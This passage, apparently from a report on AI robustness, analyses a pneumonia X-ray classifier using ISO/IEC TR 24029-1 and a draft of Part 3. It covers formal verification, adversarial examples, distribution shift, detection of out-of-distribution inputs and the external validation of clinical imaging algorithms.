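This is still above 0, so the answer is "pneumonia" at every point in the square, which completes the proof. More generally, changing both inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most $(2 + 3)\varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so the answer is stable if $5\varepsilon < 0.8$, or $\varepsilon < 0.16$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the point $(0.3, 0.4)$ is a counterexample, since the score there is $-0.2$ and the answer is "healthy".

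Proofs about neural networks are much harder, because the networks are not linear and can have millions of weights. One technique, abstract interpretation, calculates a range of possible values for each element of the network. These ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges would calculate a result between $-1$ and 1. Such errors accumulate from element to element, so the program may be unable to rule out a change of answer that could never happen, which leaves the result inconclusive. ISO/IEC also warns that formal methods can be difficult to use on large networks.

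### Why the proof does not cover a new hospital

The proof above covers a single X-ray and close variations of it. ISO/IEC notes that local guarantees do not extend to other samples, so the next patient's X-ray needs a separate proof, even at the same hospital.

A new hospital may also change the inputs by more than $\varepsilon$. Consider a healthy patient whose X-ray is at $(0.3, 0.25)$. The score is $-0.65$, and for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it never rises above $-0.15$, so the answer "healthy" is provably stable. Suppose the new hospital's scanner produces brighter images, which adds 0.4 to $x_1$. The same patient's X-ray is then at $(0.7, 0.25)$, the score is 0.15, and the classifier raises a false alarm. The proof is still valid, but it only covers changes of up to 0.1.

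The developers could prove stability for a larger $\varepsilon$, but only up to a limit. The healthy patient at $(0.3, 0.25)$ and the sick one at $(0.5, 0.6)$ need different answers, and their inputs differ by at most 0.35. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the squares around the two points overlap, and the classifier would have to answer both "healthy" and "pneumonia" in the overlap. Any classifier that distinguishes healthy patients from sick ones has a limit of this kind.

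The correct answers might change even if the images stayed the same. For example, the new hospital might have a large heart clinic. Heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs, which may look like pneumonia on an X-ray, so the image at $(0.5, 0.6)$ might now belong to a patient with heart failure. The proof guarantees that the classifier would still answer "pneumonia", which would now be incorrect.

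Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, would be more useful to the new hospital. ISO/IEC considers them feasible for systems such as collision avoidance in air traffic, where each input has a meaning and engineers can specify its valid values. For example, an engineer could list the speeds at which aircraft fly. But an X-ray network's inputs are thousands of pixels with no individual meaning, and nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images a hospital will produce.

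### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. TR 24029-1 treats such errors as "built-in malfunctions" of deep neural networks and reports that the known countermeasures are only partly effective.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a linear classifier takes in 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a weight of either 0.01 or $-0.01$. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. A doctor would be unlikely to notice the difference, but each pixel raises the score by 0.0001, so the score rises by 1 in total. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically change by only about 0.01. A network can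 therefore perform well under random noise and still fail on an adversarial change of the same size.

The draft of Part 3 treats adversarial robustness as a type of in-domain robustness. It measures this robustness by the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when an attacker may change them by up to a fixed amount. One method for constructing the changes, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, calculates whether raising each input value would raise or lower the score, then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. For the two-input classifier and the X-ray at $(0.5, 0.6)$, this reaches the worst point in the square in one step, which is $(0.4, 0.5)$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a neural network the harmful direction can change along the way, so another method, Projected Gradient Descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one.

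If an attack fails, a cleverer one might still succeed. Wang and colleagues explain that adversarial testing gives an upper bound on a network's adversarial robustness and formal verification gives a lower bound. In the two-input example, the proof for 0.1 shows that the smallest harmful change is larger than 0.1, and the counterexample at 0.2 shows that it is no larger than 0.2. The actual value is 0.16. For a real network, the two bounds may be far apart, and nobody knows where between them the actual value lies.

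Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur or transmission errors. A hospital will probably see many more blurred X-rays than tampered ones. Adversarial tests are still relevant, because a network that withstands the worst possible change of a given size also withstands every accidental change of that size. But blurring an X-ray, or tilting it by a few degrees, can alter individual pixels by far more than the small $\varepsilon$ in a typical adversarial test, so a network that passes such a test may still perform poorly on blurred images.

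### The measures in the draft on statistical methods

The draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025. The Serbian standards institute gives 28 April 2026 as the closing date for voting on ISO/IEC's draft, and the text may still change before publication. Unlike TR 24029-1, Part 3 contains requirements, so a developer could eventually claim to conform to it.

The most direct measure is the performance drop between expected and unexpected conditions. It requires the correct answer for every case in both datasets, which can be expensive if a panel of radiologists has to provide them. ISO/IEC also requires the evaluator to look at each perturbation separately, whenever possible, and at meaningful combinations. For example, a network might lose 2 points on blurred X-rays and 2 on dark ones, but 15 on X-rays that are both.

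Another measure is the failure rate in a targeted test, in which the evaluator alters each input in a specified way and counts how often the system's response breaks a rule. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. One test swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and checks that the output stays the same. Another adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the software does not rate the text as much less positive than before. For X-rays, an evaluator could rotate each image by two degrees and check that the answer does not change. These tests do not need correct answers, because the evaluator compares the system's output only with its output for the unaltered input.

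The two measures can disagree. In an invented example, an evaluator adds noise to 1,000 X-rays that a network has already classified as "pneumonia" or "healthy":

| | Correct with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct without noise** | 850 | 40 | 890 |
| **Wrong without noise** | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| **Total** | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 89% both times, so the performance drop is zero. But the network changes its answer for 80 patients, so the failure rate is 8%. If the tolerance is 5 points and the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, the network is robust by performance drop but not by failure rate. The performance drop does not reflect the 80 diagnoses that depend on noise, and the failure rate counts the 40 corrected errors as failures.

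The draft also allows evaluators to estimate the probability that a robustness property does not hold. In the two-input example, the X-ray at $(0.5, 0.6)$ failed the formal test for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ because the classifier's answer changed in one corner of the square, a small triangle with about 2% of the square's area. If every point in the square is equally likely, the probability of a changed answer is about 2%. An evaluator who had set the critical probability at 5% would therefore count the classifier as locally robust despite the failed formal test.

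Evaluators estimate this probability by sampling. If the true probability is one in a million, they would need about a million random samples to expect even one violation. The draft therefore mentions techniques from reliability engineering, which estimates how often rare failures happen. One technique works in stages, first looking for perturbations that lower the score a little, then searching near those for ones that lower it further, until the answer changes. If one in ten samples succeeds at each of six stages, the overall probability is one in a million, and the evaluator needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The result is an estimate rather than a proof, but sampling can explore a wider range of inputs and produces counterexamples that developers can study.

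Two other techniques in the same clause are more doubtful. One calculates the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident, and treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. But a network that gave every patient a pneumonia score of 0.99 would be useless despite its very low entropy (0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a score of 0.5). The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with randomly chosen elements switched off and checks how much the output varies. It has the same weakness, because a network can be consistently wrong.

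### Measures for comparing models only

The draft recommends that evaluators use two further kinds of measure only to compare models, not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". The wording is "should", so a developer could ignore this recommendation and still conform to the standard.

The first kind estimates how far an input would have to move before the network changed its answer. For the two-input classifier, the score is 0.8 and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the estimate is 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. The fastest rate of change near a given input is called the local Lipschitz constant. In a neural network it is usually unknown, so the method estimates it from a sample using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values. If the sample misses a place where the score changes especially fast, the estimated distance will be too large. The estimate is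 therefore not a guarantee, although it may still rank two networks correctly.

The second kind measures the curvature of the shape that a network's outputs form, on the theory that a simpler shape means a more robust network. This scale has no natural point at which a network becomes robust enough for a hospital.

Cross-validation is also mainly useful for comparisons. Developers divide their data into several parts, train a network on all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. ISO/IEC suggests that a model whose results vary little between the parts is robust and generalizes well, but describes the method as giving only a rough estimate. The suggestion is too optimistic for medical data, because similar results on different parts of one hospital's X-rays are weak evidence of how the model will perform at other hospitals. Because cross-validation trains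 a new network each time, it also tests the training procedure more than the network that the hospital will use.

### Paired data and separate datasets

To measure the effect of a change, an evaluator needs data with and without it. The draft describes two ways to get such data.

In paired data, each case appears twice, once under normal and once under abnormal conditions. The two versions should be a "minimal pair", meaning they differ only in the property under test. An X-ray and the same X-ray with added noise are a minimal pair. If the network gets the first right and the second wrong, the noise must be the reason, because the images are otherwise identical.

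The alternative is to use two separate datasets, such as X-rays from two hospitals. The datasets can differ in size and source, but ISO/IEC requires the main difference between them to be the property under test. This is hard to achieve with patients. Suppose an evaluator wants to test the effect of hospital B's older scanner, and finds that sensitivity is 92% at hospital A and 84% at B. The scanner could explain the 8-point difference, but so could milder pneumonia among B's patients or radiologists who label X-rays differently.

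Paired images could help separate the causes. The evaluator could process A's images to look as if they came from B's scanner. If sensitivity on the processed images is 90%, the scanner probably accounts for about 2 of the 8 points, and other causes for the rest. This estimate depends on how realistic the imitation is. Scanning the same patients on both machines would be more convincing, but it would expose them to more radiation.

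Many of the differences that matter to hospitals can't be tested with paired data. Nobody can produce a version of an adult's X-ray that differs only in the patient being a child, or a version of hospital A that differs only in having hospital B's patients. Evaluators therefore tend to have the clearest evidence about artificial changes, such as added noise, and weaker evidence about why performance drops at a real new site. The draft accordingly associates paired data with targeted tests, and separate datasets with performance drops.

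### Who should set the threshold?

A system can be judged robust based on its performance drop, failure rate or estimated probability of violation. For each measure, ISO/IEC requires the evaluator to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context, existing knowledge and good practice. The developers must also justify their choice in the documentation. But the draft gives no numerical threshold for any of the measures, even as an example.

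There are good reasons for this. If a network only sorts X-rays so that radiologists see the suspicious ones first, a 10-point drop in sensitivity makes some patients wait longer, but a radiologist still looks at every image. If a hospital uses the same network to send patients home without a radiologist's opinion, the same drop means that 10 more of every 100 sick patients go home untreated. A single number for both uses would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second. SC 42 also wrote the draft for every industry, with examples mostly about speech recognition and text, so it would be poorly placed to decide how many cases of pneumonia a hospital may miss. TR 24029-1 had already described robustness evaluation as case-specific.

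On the other hand, the draft leaves the decision mostly to the developer, who wants the system to pass. A developer could set the threshold at a 30-point drop, justify it in writing and measure a drop of 25 points. Under the draft's wording, the evaluator "shall" then consider the system robust. A second developer with a threshold of 3 points and a drop of 4 would have to report a failure, although its system is far less affected by the change. Buyers could compare the two systems only if they saw the thresholds and the measured drops. The draft requires developers to document the thresholds but has no rule about showing them to buyers.

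The rule about setting thresholds in advance is also weak. Developers who have not chosen a threshold when the project begins must choose one during design and development, after considering a baseline evaluation of performance. By then they know roughly how well the system performs and can pick a threshold it will probably meet. The draft also compares the measured drop with the threshold without allowing for chance, so a system can pass a small test by luck. TR 24029-1, by contrast, included a statistical test in the decision.

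Omitting a numerical threshold is therefore reasonable, but letting the developer choose one is a defect. SC 42 could have required someone independent, such as the hospital or a regulator, to approve the threshold. It could also have required every claim of robustness to include the threshold and the measured result. TR 24029-1 allows for approval by stakeholders but does not require it.

Once a system is in use, the draft requires the organization to collect representative data regularly and test the system against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is high. If the original tolerance was 30 points, the hospital's routine checks would not raise an alarm until the system had lost 30 points.

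## Is robustness the same as performance on out-of-distribution data?

Machine-learning researchers often equate robustness with performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution than some reference data. Wang and colleagues found that many studies use "OOD" for any robustness problem involving abnormal inputs. Tamponi and colleagues treat natural robustness, distribution shift and OOD data as names for the same topic.

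Robustness in the ISO/IEC sense is different from performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If a hardware fault makes a network misread ordinary X-rays, robustness has failed even though the data haven't changed. A network could also read OOD X-rays better than any competitor and still do much worse on them than on its usual ones. Its OOD performance would be high, but it would not be robust, because it would not have maintained its level of performance.

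### Out of which distribution?

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is unclear unless the writer says what the data is being compared with. According to *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), researchers often leave the definition vague. Most of them compare new data with the training data. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 instead mainly uses the domain of use, which is the inputs and conditions the system is intended for.

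The two references can lead to opposite answers, just as "dissimilar" and "atypical" can in TR 24029-1. Suppose developers train a pneumonia network on X-rays of adults, some from hospital wards and some from a tuberculosis screening programme. The manufacturer sells it for emergency patients aged 12 and over.

| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain of use** | Adult with a fever in the emergency department | 13-year-old in the emergency department |
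| **Outside the domain of use** | Healthy adult at a screening programme | Newborn in intensive care |

The network wasn't trained on X-rays like the 13-year-old's, but the manufacturer has promised that the network can read such X-rays, so the hospital has a legitimate complaint if it can't. The network would probably do well on the screening X-ray, because it was trained on similar ones, but the manufacturer has made no claim about screening. A hospital can usually find the domain of use in the instructions, but it may never learn exactly what was in the training data.

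*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses yet another reference, the accuracy of human viewers on undistorted images, and tests statistically whether each distortion changes that accuracy. The strongest reduction in contrast did (p = 0.0025), while one setting of the "eidolon" distortion had no detectable effect (p = 0.75). This scale is useful for comparing the mistakes of people and machines, but an adversarial change that no doctor would notice would count as no shift, even if it changed the network's answer.

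Whichever reference distribution is used, a single input can be rare but cannot really have a different distribution. If women over 80 make up 5% of patients at one hospital and 40% at another, the distributions differ, even though no single image would be unusual at either hospital.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let $x$ be an X-ray and $y$ the patient's true condition. (A small $p$ stands for probability here, whereas $P(c)$ stood for performance in the three readings of the definition.) The joint distribution of images and conditions can be written in two ways:

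$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, scarred lungs might appear more often in X-rays at a hospital in a former mining town, but any given image still indicates pneumonia with the same probability as elsewhere. The network's accuracy at that hospital falls if it reads scarred lungs less accurately than other images, rises if it reads them more accurately, and stays the same if it reads all images equally well.

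*Prevalence shift*, also known as label shift, is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Moving from a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia to a programme where 2% do is an example, provided that the sick patients at both look alike on X-rays. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay where they were, but the PPV falls, as the screening example showed. Calibration also suffers. Suppose a well-calibrated network gives a patient in the clinic a score of 0.2, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds fall from 1 to 9 in the clinic to 1 to 49 in the programme, so the patient's odds there are

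$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1/49}{1/9} = \frac{9}{196} \approx 0.046$$

This is a probability of about 4%. A doctor who read the score of 0.2 as 20% would overestimate the risk almost fivefold. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can correct every score with the same formula, without retraining the network.

*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose a medical society lowers the systolic blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140 to 130 mmHg. A system that learned the old threshold perfectly is now wrong about every patient between the two values. If 150 of 1,000 patients are in that range, accuracy drops from 100% to 85%. The hospital could not detect this by monitoring the inputs, because the patients and their readings have not changed.

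These categories overlap. The prevalence shift above also changed $p(y \mid x)$, because the same image meant a 20% risk in one place and a 4% risk in the other. New equipment is a common example of covariate shift, but it can also change $p(y \mid x)$. In the two-input example from the previous section, a brighter scanner moved a healthy patient's X-ray to $(0.7, 0.25)$, where the old scanner's images would mostly have shown pneumonia. Evaluators therefore need to test equipment directly. *Robust machine learning* (An, Zhao and Du, 2026) describes a study of software that estimates bone density from CT scans. The researchers tested it on scanners from several vendors and compared its estimates with a reference method.

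A shift can be especially harmful if the network relies on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that has no stable connection to the disease. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken on portable machines, so a network might learn to recognize portable machines instead of pneumonia. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) demonstrates this with hair colour. A network trained only on people with black hair gave lower predicted probabilities for people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, reversing the correlation in the test data also reversed the predictions.

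*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result with clinical data. The study added an artificial spurious correlation to the training data and reversed it in the test data. In the extreme cases, a model with standard training relied completely on this correlation and did worse than chance. Training methods designed for new settings helped in those cases, but their results were still poor compared with those of a model trained without the artificial correlation.

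### In-domain and OOD robustness in the draft of Part 3

In the draft, ISO/IEC divided robustness into two types. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions inside the domain of use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it.

The draft's main example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file all test in-domain robustness. So do technical terms borrowed from English, which are unusual but belong to the language. Some words and pronunciation differ in Austrian German, so it is outside the domain and tests OOD robustness. An evaluator can test OOD robustness on Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or include every variety of German spoken outside Germany.

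Developers can test the system on Austrian German without having designed it for Austrians. According to ISO/IEC, the purpose of such a test is to help users understand what would happen if they used the system in Austria. The manufacturer of the pneumonia network could likewise test it on newborns and publish the results without recommending it for them. These results would be useful because a busy hospital may well try the software on a patient who is too young for it.

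But ISO/IEC did not apply the distinction consistently. In the general clause on robustness properties, OOD robustness also covers conditions where familiar data are "distributed differently". Yet distribution-shift robustness, which ISO/IEC defined as the ability to generalize to data from a different distribution than the training data, appears under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment".

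The two passages can be partly reconciled because the first is about departure from the domain of use and the second is about departure from the training data. The example of the 13-year-old shows that data can depart from the training data without leaving the domain. The draft does not explain this distinction, and its clause on performance drops adds to the confusion. The decision in that clause rests on comparing in-domain with out-of-domain data, while the clause on verification also requires evaluators to measure drops from perturbations inside the domain.

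The label can affect how buyers interpret a result. Suppose a network has no upper age limit, and its accuracy falls by 8 points at hospitals where most patients are over 80. These patients are all within the domain of use, but the vendor could report the drop under OOD robustness because ages there are distributed differently. A buyer might then think the drop concerns patients the network does not cover. However, the draft requires organizations to document the domain of use and the type of robustness they assess, so a careful reader of that documentation could spot the problem.

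### When only the mix of patients changes

ISO/IEC illustrated "distributed differently" with a speech recognition system whose users shift from half male to 80% male. The draft gives no accuracy figures, but a hypothetical diagnostic network might be right about 95% of men and 85% of women. Its overall accuracy would then depend on the mix of patients, even though it gives the same output for any given person. Accuracy would be 90% with equal numbers of men and women, $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 85 = 93\%$ at a hospital with 80% men, and 87% at a hospital with 80% women.

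ISO/IEC counts a change like the fall from 90% to 87% as a robustness concern, and the hospital with more women does get 13 errors per 100 patients instead of 10. But the network was always worse for women, which the equal mix made less visible, so it did not respond badly to anything. The draft treats a comparison of performance on different parts of the domain as an analysis of performance, which it distinguishes from robustness. The 10-point gap between men and women would therefore be a matter of performance, while the 3-point fall that results from it would be a matter of robustness.

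The mix becomes more of a problem when something else changes too. Suppose a worse scanner costs the network 3 points for both men and women:

| Scanner | Share of men | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Overall accuracy | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 50% | 95% | 85% | 90% | – |
| **Original** | 80% | 95% | 85% | 93% | −3 points |
| **Original** | 20% | 95% | 85% | 87% | 3 points |
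| **Worse** | 50% | 92% | 82% | 87% | 3 points |
| **Worse** | 80% | 92% | 82% | 90% | 0 points |
| **Worse** | 20% | 92% | 82% | 84% | 6 points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the network passes with the worse scanner at the hospital with 80% men and fails at the one with 80% women. The scanner lowers accuracy for each group of patients by the same amount at both hospitals, but overall accuracy does not drop at the first.

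An evaluator can separate the two effects by measuring accuracy in each group. Let $w_g$ be the share of patients in group $g$ and $a_g$ the accuracy in that group under the expected conditions, and let $w'_g$ and $a'_g$ be the same quantities under the changed conditions. The change in overall accuracy is

$$\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,a_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(a'_g - a_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within the groups. For the last row of the table, the mix contributes $-0.3 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 85 = -3$ points and the scanner contributes another $-3$, for a total of $-6$.

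The remedies also differ. The hospital could replace the scanner or process its images, but it cannot change its mix of patients, so the developers would have to improve the network's performance on women. If they publish results for each group, a hospital can at least work out the effect of its own mix before buying the network.

This only works for groups that somebody has thought to measure. Two hospitals with the same number of women can still differ in how ill those women are. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) suggests that such hidden differences matter. It scored images by how confusing they were for trained models and found more of the confusing images in the OOD test sets than in the in-distribution set. It identified this change in the mix of images as a major source of the drop in accuracy. However, the images were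 grouped by how confusing they were for the models, so a hospital could not have recognized the groups from patient records.

### Detecting unusual inputs and handing them over

Low accuracy on OOD data is less dangerous if the system detects unusual inputs and passes them to a doctor. Detecting these inputs, called OOD detection, is separate from both high OOD performance and a small performance drop from in-distribution data.

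High OOD performance and a small drop can already diverge, as models A and B did. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) includes real figures of this kind. On one task, accuracy fell from 65% to 60% when the researchers changed the symbols for the answer options. On another it fell from 98% to 83% when they changed the language. The drop is smaller in the first case, but accuracy after the change is much higher in the second. (The tasks differ in difficulty, so the figures do not show which skill is better overall.)

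The definition of robustness is about maintaining performance, so it most naturally covers the drop in performance or, on the floor reading, a required level. Clause 4.1.1 of TR 24029-1 is closer to OOD performance. Neither passage mentions detection, but under the draft of Part 3, handover to an operator can count towards robustness, so the evaluator may assess how well the system detects the unusual condition instead of how well it handles it.

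In an invented example, a hospital sends 1,000 X-rays to a network, 900 of adults and 100 of children. The network is right about 90% of the adults and 60% of the children, which makes 870 correct answers. The hospital adds a detector that flags 80 of the children and, by mistake, 90 of the adults. Radiologists read these 170 images and are right about 90% of them. If the network's accuracy on the remaining images is unchanged, the number of correct answers is

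$$0.9 \times 810 + 0.6 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 170 = 894$$

Accuracy rises from 87% to 89.4%, almost the level for adults alone. The network still performs as poorly on children's X-rays as before, and the improvement requires 170 extra readings by the hospital's radiologists, more than half of them for ordinary adults. If no radiologist is available at night, the improvement is lost until morning.

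One detection method, deep k-nearest neighbours, uses the list of numbers that the network calculates internally for each input. It measures the distance between a new input's numbers and those of its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training examples, and flags the input if that distance exceeds a cut-off. This assumes that the network is less accurate on inputs far from the training data.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of radar images, found little support for the assumption. It compared the accuracy of each of 50 models with the share of inputs that the method judged to be in-distribution. The correlation was statistically significant on only one dataset, where it was between 0.30 and 0.36, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in accuracy. Radar images differ from X-rays, and the study compared models rather than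 individual patients, but a hospital would be unwise to take a low number of flagged images as proof that the network is performing well.

A detector that examines one image at a time cannot detect some shifts. If the share of women among patients rises from 50% to 80%, each woman's X-ray is as ordinary as before, and if the definition of a disease changes, the images do not change at all. Spurious correlations can also cause a detector to miss OOD inputs. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* includes a theoretical analysis of why models that rely on features of the environment are bad at detecting these inputs. For example, if a network has learned to associate portable machines with pneumonia, a detector based on it might not flag a portable X-ray of an unfamiliar disease.

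### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Hospitals often see only a vendor's results on in-distribution data, meaning data that resemble the training data. Researchers have studied whether models that do better on in-distribution data also do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that the two accuracies were strongly correlated across a wide range of models. They tested photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, among others. The correlation is clearest after a probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% then counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. If $A_{\text{in}}(m)$ and $A_{\text{out}}(m)$ are the in-distribution and OOD accuracy of model $m$,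 the models lie approximately on a line when

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}(m)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}(m))\right| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } m$$

with a fixed slope $a$ and a small $\epsilon$.

A year earlier, Taori and colleagues had proposed *effective robustness*, which is the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In an invented example with $a = 2$, models C, D and E lie on the line and model F lies above it:

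| | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy | Performance drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model C** | 80% | 66% | 14 points | 0 points |
| **Model D** | 90% | 74% | 16 points | 0 points |
| **Model E** | 95% | 79% | 16 points | 0 points |
| **Model F** | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 6 points |

None of these models meets a tolerance of 5 points, even though C, D and E fall exactly on the line. A strong correlation would help a hospital choose the best of several models, but it isn't evidence that any of them maintains its performance. Effective robustness isn't robustness in the ISO/IEC sense either, because model F performs 6 points better than expected and still loses 10 points.

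Later studies found exceptions to the line. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models that look for tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks of the same design and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starting points, for one to ten rounds, producing 1,000 models. In nearly all of the networks, the models that did better on images from the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on images from the new one. The pattern was even clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features.

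Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the downward trend because of how they selected their models. The trend vanished when Teney's team kept only the models with ten rounds of training and plotted all ten networks together. The team also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets.

The most relevant evidence for the pneumonia network comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to tell X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, in-distribution and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a large set of OOD images that made this correlation as low as possible. It found 55,000 images,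 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

The overall trend can reverse within a group that contains most of the images. Suppose a test set has one group of 770 images and another of 230. Model G is right about 580 images in the larger group and 140 in the smaller, while model H is right about 560 and 200. H is more accurate overall, with 760 correct answers to G's 720, but G is more accurate on the larger group, which contains 77% of the images. A hospital whose patients resemble that group should buy G.

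The researchers took several precautions against producing the reversed trend merely through their choice of images. They used some models to choose the images and different ones to measure the correlation. Random selections of images preserved the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen images were not simply the hardest. The algorithm also could not always find a large set that reversed the trend. On one collection of photographs and drawings, it reached a clearly negative correlation for only 6% of the images. On tissue images from two hospitals, the shares were about 25% and 40%.

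The finding therefore seems real, but it is hard for a hospital to use. The chosen X-rays included more patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, but there was no simple rule for recognizing these X-rays. The researchers also picked the images farthest from the training data, much as a detector would, but did not find the negative correlations.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets still showed accuracy on the line, so a model can do well on a popular OOD dataset because the dataset lacks the shifts that would hurt it. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building tests around natural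 events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic.

The reference is again a problem for general-purpose models that process both images and text. Salaudeen and colleagues applied such models to the chest X-rays without further training, and the correlation on the difficult images was 0.94. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models' training data may have included no X-rays from the five collections, in which case all the images were OOD, or it may have included all of them, since the collections are public. An evaluator who does not know a model's training data cannot tell which test data are OOD relative to it, and would have to use the domain of use as the reference instead.

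## How much does the performance of clinical systems change when patients, sites or equipment change?

Diagnostic systems usually perform worse at a new hospital, but the size of the drop varies widely. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images, each tested on data from its original source and on outside data. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the outside data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

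If a hospital tolerated a drop of up to 5 points (0.05 of AUC or 5 percentage points of accuracy), about half of these algorithms would fail. Most vendors intend such products for use at other hospitals, so those hospitals are within the domain of use. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics associated with larger drops, so a buyer could not have predicted which algorithms would fail. The true failure rate may be higher, because the review covers only published studies and developers have little reason to publish disappointing results.

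### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia and tested them at three American hospital systems. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives each AUC with its 95% confidence interval.

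| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | Tested elsewhere | AUC elsewhere | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 5.5 points |
| **NIH** | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 2.5 points |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 8.5 points |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 4.6 points |
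| **NIH and Mount Sinai** | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 11.6 points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, three of the five comparisons fail. The two passes are weak evidence because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The interval for the Mount Sinai network in Indiana runs from about 13 points below its home result to about 4 points above it.

The largest drop, 11.6 points, is mostly due to measuring from the score on pooled test images. Zech and colleagues' network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored lower than in Indiana when tested on each source separately, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's.

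Pooling raised the AUC because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays showed it, than at the NIH, where 1.2% did. In the pooled data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Now imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. It ranks a sick–healthy pair correctly if the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which is true of about 73% of pairs. Another 25% are ties, because both patients are from the same hospital, so the AUC is

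$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

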